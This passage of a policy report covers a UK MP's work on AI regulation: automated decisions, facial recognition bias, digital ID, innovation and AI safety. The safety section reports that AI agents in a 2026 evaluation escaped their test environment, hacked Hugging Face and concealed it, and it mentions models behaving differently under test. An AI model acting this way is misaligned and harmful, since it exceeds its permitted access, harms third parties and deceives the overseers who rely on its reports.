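| When software alone may decide | With explicit consent, for a contract, or where another law allowed it | On most legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records | Added limits where the decision affects a child |
| Human involvement | Not defined in the article | Must be "meaningful" | Reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision |
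| Explanation | General information about the logic | Information about the decision | A free, personal explanation, including what could have led to a better result |
| Challenge | Human review and a chance to contest, in most cases | Human review and a chance to contest | The same, with action on requests within a month |

The definition of human involvement affects everything else in the table. An official at the benefits office might approve 200 fraud flags a day without opening the files. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the decisions are not automated in law and the claimants lose the safeguards. The test under Amendment 41 would have been whether the official could understand, challenge and alter each decision. Amendment 43 set a similar test for the separate rules on law enforcement.

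Gardner told MPs that this part of the Bill was "close to my heart". She called some of the additions in amendment 46 very welcome and said Parliament could consider the amendments in future. But she thought they read more like secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, and that the Bill worked better as it stood. She based this view partly on earlier work with a regulator, and noted that she was new to Parliament.

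Ministers can update a deadline or the format of an explanation much faster through regulations than Parliament can through a new Act, and clause 80 gave them power to say more about what counts as meaningful involvement. But ministers do not have to use this power, and MPs generally cannot amend the regulations if they do. Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs the all-party group on AI with Gardner, argued in the Lords that people needed to know when a significant decision was automated, why it went the way it did and how to challenge it. His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*.

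Gardner's objection applies more to amendment 46, which set time limits and plain-language rules, than to amendment 41, a single sentence about whom the law protects. Her earlier work supports the amendments. Women Leading in AI asked in 2019 that people be told what would change a decision, and amendment 46 would have required an organisation either to tell them this or to identify the factors that decided the case. Her 2022 article described a junior administrator who defers to the software, the problem amendment 41 addressed. MPs made no changes to clause 80 that day.

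### Facial recognition

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In a retrospective search after a crime, they compare an image of a suspect with stored photographs. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, Parliament's research office. Live systems scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live systems.

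On 23 March 2026 Gardner asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, about live systems. She said a number of wrongful arrests had been linked to them, and that one force had paused its use the week before because of racial bias. She wanted assurances about oversight and auditing, and a date for the promised legal framework. Mahmood gave no date, but replied that police could use live systems only in targeted, time-limited deployments to find people on a watchlist (Hansard, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2026).

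The claim about wrongful arrests is disputed. In February the Home Office had said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026), that it was not aware of anyone arrested in the previous year because a live system misidentified them. A wrongful stop can still be serious. Vickers's *MPs Urge Restrictions On Police Using Live Facial Recognition* describes the case of Shaun Thompson, who was held outside London Bridge station for about 30 minutes after a live camera misidentified him. Officers let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport.

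The campaign group Liberty also raised allegations with Parliament's human rights committee that men from ethnic minorities were wrongfully arrested after facial recognition misidentified them. The committee's letter, published by UK Parliament, does not limit the allegations to live cameras, and Gardner may have been thinking of cases from retrospective searches. The Home Secretary has asked the police inspectorate to examine retrospective searches, including any wrongful arrests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

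Test results differ between the two kinds of system. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published its tests of the algorithm used for retrospective searches of the national database. At one setting, the algorithm wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people overall and 9.9% for Black women. These figures are consistent with Liberty's statement that false matches were 100 times as likely for Asian faces as for white ones. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm.

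The laboratory's 2023 test of the live system used in London and South Wales was more reassuring. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, though lower settings produced more false alerts for Black people. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, about one passer-by in 6,000 would set off a false alert.

The law does not normally treat an alert as an automated decision, because an officer decides whether to stop someone. As with the benefits official, much depends on whether the officer really questions the match. The Home Office requires independent bias tests for algorithms it funds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). But a separate answer in *Police* (2026) shows that the department has not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications or assessed the case for a compensation scheme.

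The framework Gardner asked about has moved slowly. The consultation opened in December 2025. In July 2026 a minister said that a police reform Bill would bring clearer rules and independent oversight, while the government spent over £11 million on 40 new live facial recognition units, according to Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* (2026). That month, peers questioned Mahmood about the delay. Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that she had not decided what to do about shops that use the technology.

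### The register of algorithms and digital ID

Central government publishes descriptions of its algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common template introduced in 2022. There were six records at launch and 23 by December 2024, when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, knew of 74 areas of automated decision-making. Holmes, a peer who wanted stronger safeguards in clause 80, cited the gap to argue that departments' records were not keeping up with their use of automated decisions. The number of records has since reached 125.

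That is an improvement, but the number of records cannot show how many tools are missing. Departments write their own entries, and the standard does not generally require police forces to publish any. People also need to know where to look. A claimant refused a benefit is unlikely to search a government website for the software involved, whereas the mark Gardner proposed in 2020 would have appeared on the refusal letter.

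Identity checks raise similar problems for people who cannot easily challenge a system. On 8 December 2025, MPs debated a petition against the government's planned digital ID. Gardner acknowledged the petitioners' strong feelings, but said that linking digital ID to issues such as jury trials and taxation was "doing people no favours". She called for a calm discussion based on better information. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Gardner* lists her four contributions.

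Gardner described applying for a mortgage, when a company emailed her a link and asked her to upload bank statements, utility bills, her passport and her driving licence. She said she was lucky to have both forms of photo ID. A digital ID could let people prove a single fact, such as their age, without handing over so many documents to a private company. It could also shut out people who lack a suitable phone or whose face the software fails to match. New clause 7, proposed during the passage of the 2025 Act, would have made organisations offer a non-digital check wherever reasonably practicable, but it did not become law.

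## The case for regulation and the place of AI safety

Gardner set out her general case for regulation before any of these votes, in her maiden speech on 2 September 2024, during a debate on technology in public services. She had come to Parliament from the health regulators' joint advice service. The speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), a collection of her contributions.

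Gardner said that diagnostic tools, particularly in radiology, could save hours of work but should not replace human oversight. As examples of what could go wrong, she cited biased models used in child welfare and benefit fraud cases. She said governance had to be transparent and accountable, and always follow a "safety first" principle. She also wanted it to involve several disciplines, along with the people who would use the technology or be affected by it.

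She did not define "safety first". In the benefits office, it would favour checking each flag before stopping a payment, so the office bears the cost of any delay. The principle is harder to apply in a hospital, where delay can also do harm. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve a tool that finds cancers doctors miss, some patients will get their diagnosis too late.

### Regulation and innovation

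In her January 2025 speech on the creative industries, Gardner rejected the idea that regulation inhibits innovation. "It simply does not," she told MPs, citing her experience as a researcher and AI ethicist. She argued that transparency and enforceable rules encourage high standards and good-quality AI.

There are good reasons to think that rules can help. A hospital cannot easily test a supplier's software, so it may be more willing to buy software that a regulator has checked. If rules require testing, a company that tests its product properly is also less likely to lose a contract to a cheaper rival that skips the tests. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, similarly said two weeks before Gardner's speech that people would not explore AI confidently unless they felt protected.

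Gardner's statement is not always true, though. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps and found that the European Union's data protection law drove about a third of available apps off Google's store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. They estimated that consumers were worse off, not counting any gain in privacy.

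Other research suggests that the effect depends on the kind of rule and the market. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first medical device of its type took 34% longer to get through American approval than later ones. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank when the regulator published clear guidelines. Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017) studied German companies and found that regulation was associated with more efficient innovation in settled markets but less efficient innovation in uncertain ones, where formal standards did better. AI is an uncertain market, so this result raises a problem for Gardner's view that standards are too weak without a law behind them.

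Fixed costs burden small firms most. A £50,000 assessment would cost a company with sales of £1 million 5% of its annual revenue, but one with sales of £100 million 0.05%. Exempting small firms, however, can reduce innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen examined French labour rules that apply from 50 employees. They found that firms just below that size innovated less, since growth would bring them under the rules, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%.

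Gardner shares some of this concern. While questioning witnesses on a cyber security bill in February 2026, she said she was "a little worried" about the burden on very small businesses, especially if a regulator designated them as critical suppliers. She also described proportionality as an accepted principle of regulation. Her position in practice is therefore more moderate than her 2025 statement and easier to defend.

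### What Gardner wants from regulators

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services, such as health and energy, and some of the companies that supply them. Gardner told the committee examining the bill that businesses might have to deal with as many as 14 regulators, which often gave conflicting guidance. She had worked for several regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office.

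Gardner asked whether a single cyber regulator would work better. Ian Hulme of the Information Commissioner's Office replied that it would have to concentrate on the greatest risks and might cover some sectors less thoroughly. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, feared it would resort to minimum standards that could apply everywhere, but saw a case for letting companies report an incident only once. Staff from NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde said they reported cyber incidents to a Scottish health authority, and serious data breaches to both the Information Commissioner and the Scottish government.

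Gardner did not commit to supporting a single regulator. When the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that ministers publish plans for a single reporting channel within 12 months, she called the idea laudable but the timetable very tight. Her health service project had attempted something similar, and its staff were still fixing faults after three years. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told her that government departments oversaw the regulators and that ministers would report on the whole system every five years, though this would do little to help a company that had received contradictory instructions from regulators.

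Her other main concern was who is liable when something fails. The benefits office might buy its fraud tool from a supplier that adapts another company's model and runs it on a third company's computers. If the tool fails, each company can blame the next. Gardner distinguished accountability, which means having to answer for a risk, from liability for the harm. She repeatedly asked whether the law should require companies to put a board member in charge of cyber risk. Her questions suggest she would keep liability with the company, because she thought placing it on one director would cause problems.

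One witness, Richard Starnes, thought company law already made directors responsible, although nobody had used it that way. Another, Chris Parker, expected liability rules to develop as they had for corporate manslaughter, but wanted to leave them out of this Bill. Neither explained how a claimant would recover money from a long chain of suppliers.

Gardner wants similar checks on public spending. In March 2026 she welcomed the government's £500 million sovereign AI fund, meant to build up British AI, but asked who would receive the money and what value judgements would guide the choice. According to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty Debate*, she called for audits of the outcomes and for oversight that continued "beyond product timeframe". She also warned ministers against being dazzled by large technology companies. Such audits would need targets set at the start. Without them,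 a company could spend its grant and publish a successful demonstration, and nobody could tell whether the public had gained.

In the same speech she complained that people used "technology", "digital" and "AI" as if they meant the same thing. A loose definition of AI could let an ordinary website upgrade qualify for AI funding, while a narrow one could let the maker of a simple scoring tool avoid rules written for AI. But precise definitions go out of date. Ian Levy of Amazon had advised the cyber committee against naming specific technologies in the Bill. A law that covered any automated decision would apply to the fraud tool however its maker described it.

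At a joint committee hearing in February 2025, Gardner asked what labelling AI-generated content would involve technically and how people would see it, according to Beyond the Vote. That July she told MPs that social media business models encouraged the spread of dangerous content, and she singled out recommendation algorithms, according to Westminster Brief.

Developers can mark AI-generated content with a visible label, a hidden watermark or a record of its origin in the metadata. A screenshot usually strips out the metadata, and people who run their own models can switch off the watermark. Enforceable rules would therefore have to cover the platforms that distribute the content as well as the developers. Even a reliable label would show only how a video was made, and a genuine clip with a false date can mislead people just as badly.

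### Ethics and safety

Neither Gardner nor Women Leading in AI is known to have made a statement on existential risk, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety or a frontier AI bill. The same is true of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and the parliamentary campaigns about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human intellect. MPs discussed existential risk in a December 2025 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). Westminster Brief lists no speech by Gardner in that debate, but its archive is incomplete.

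More than 125 lawmakers back a campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Lord Clement-Jones, Gardner's co-chair on the all-party AI group, as a supporter, but does not list Gardner. An MP may stay off such a list for many reasons, so her absence is not evidence that she opposes the campaign. Her work suggests that she gives priority to present harms, but she has not said so in these terms.

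Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) argued that alarm about catastrophes distracted from the everyday risks that women and marginalised genders face. Investigators can count the people a biased tool has harmed and often know how to correct the problem, but nobody can estimate the probability of losing control of AI with similar confidence. A large enough imagined disaster can also seem to outweigh any real injury. Open Rights Group's campaign page *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* calls for bans on AI that claims to predict crime or makes decisions about welfare and asylum, and such systems can ruin lives without being especially intelligent.

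People who put loss of control first reply that it might be irreversible. The recourse Gardner wants for claimants would not help against a system its operators could no longer stop. Some evidence of the danger already exists. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) explains that during an internal evaluation in 2026, agents using an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

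In a letter to the prime minister in November, the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. The institute described itself as highly uncertain but warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. If that is right, a government that waited for measurable harm could act too late.

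Some of the same powers would help with both problems. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Matt Clifford, who worked on the Bletchley summit, told MPs that unacceptable bias was a safety risk. A duty to report serious incidents could cover a diagnostic tool that misses illness in women as well as an agent that breaks out of a test. Independent auditors with the power to stop a product would be useful in either case. Human oversight can also fail in the same way, whether an official approves 200 fraud flags a day or an engineer approves code faster than anyone could read it.

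The overlap has limits. An auditor can find the gap between Group A and Group B by comparing results that the benefits office already holds. An auditor of a frontier model has to look for abilities that nobody has yet used and consider whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Few people can do the second job, and a regulator with a fixed budget would still have to decide how many to hire. Ministers would still have to choose between addressing present and future harms, though shared powers make that choice less stark.

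### UK policy in late 2026

The government wants existing regulators to oversee most AI at the point of use, as a minister explained in a September 2025 answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. The medical devices regulator, for example, deals with a diagnostic tool, and the financial regulator with a lending model. This approach suits most of the systems Gardner talks about, because people who know a sector can judge the harm. It works less well for a general-purpose model that does something dangerous in a laboratory before any customer has used it.

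Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. Rough reports that by October 2026 the government had neither introduced it nor used the new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety. Narayan told that year's Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought this overstated the law, since a developer can train on licensed material. Copyright law also does not require anyone to test whether a model is safe.

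The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban on developing or operating superintelligence, in a bill that ControlAI drafted. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it in September, but the government said the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

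Ministers have moved faster on preparing for incidents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement on 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced work on a specialist team to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He said Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks, and confirmed that the AI Security Institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the institute had needed weeks of talks with the companies and the American government to keep its pre-release access to models. That access would be more secure if it were a legal right.

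Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI began to help build its successors. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. People should be able to detect when AI is going wrong and intervene, and developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. These principles, which so far have no legal force, overlap with what Gardner wants in public services, but Burnham aimed them at the companies that build the most powerful models.

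The cyber bill that Gardner helped to examine may become the first law to deal with some of these risks. Narayan said in an October statement that ministers were considering changes to cover loss of control, including ways to identify and report near misses. Such changes would add to the reporting duties that Gardner and the witnesses already found hard to coordinate. Burnham confirmed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Self reports that the government will propose an amendment committing it to review whether the bill's new rules should cover government services.
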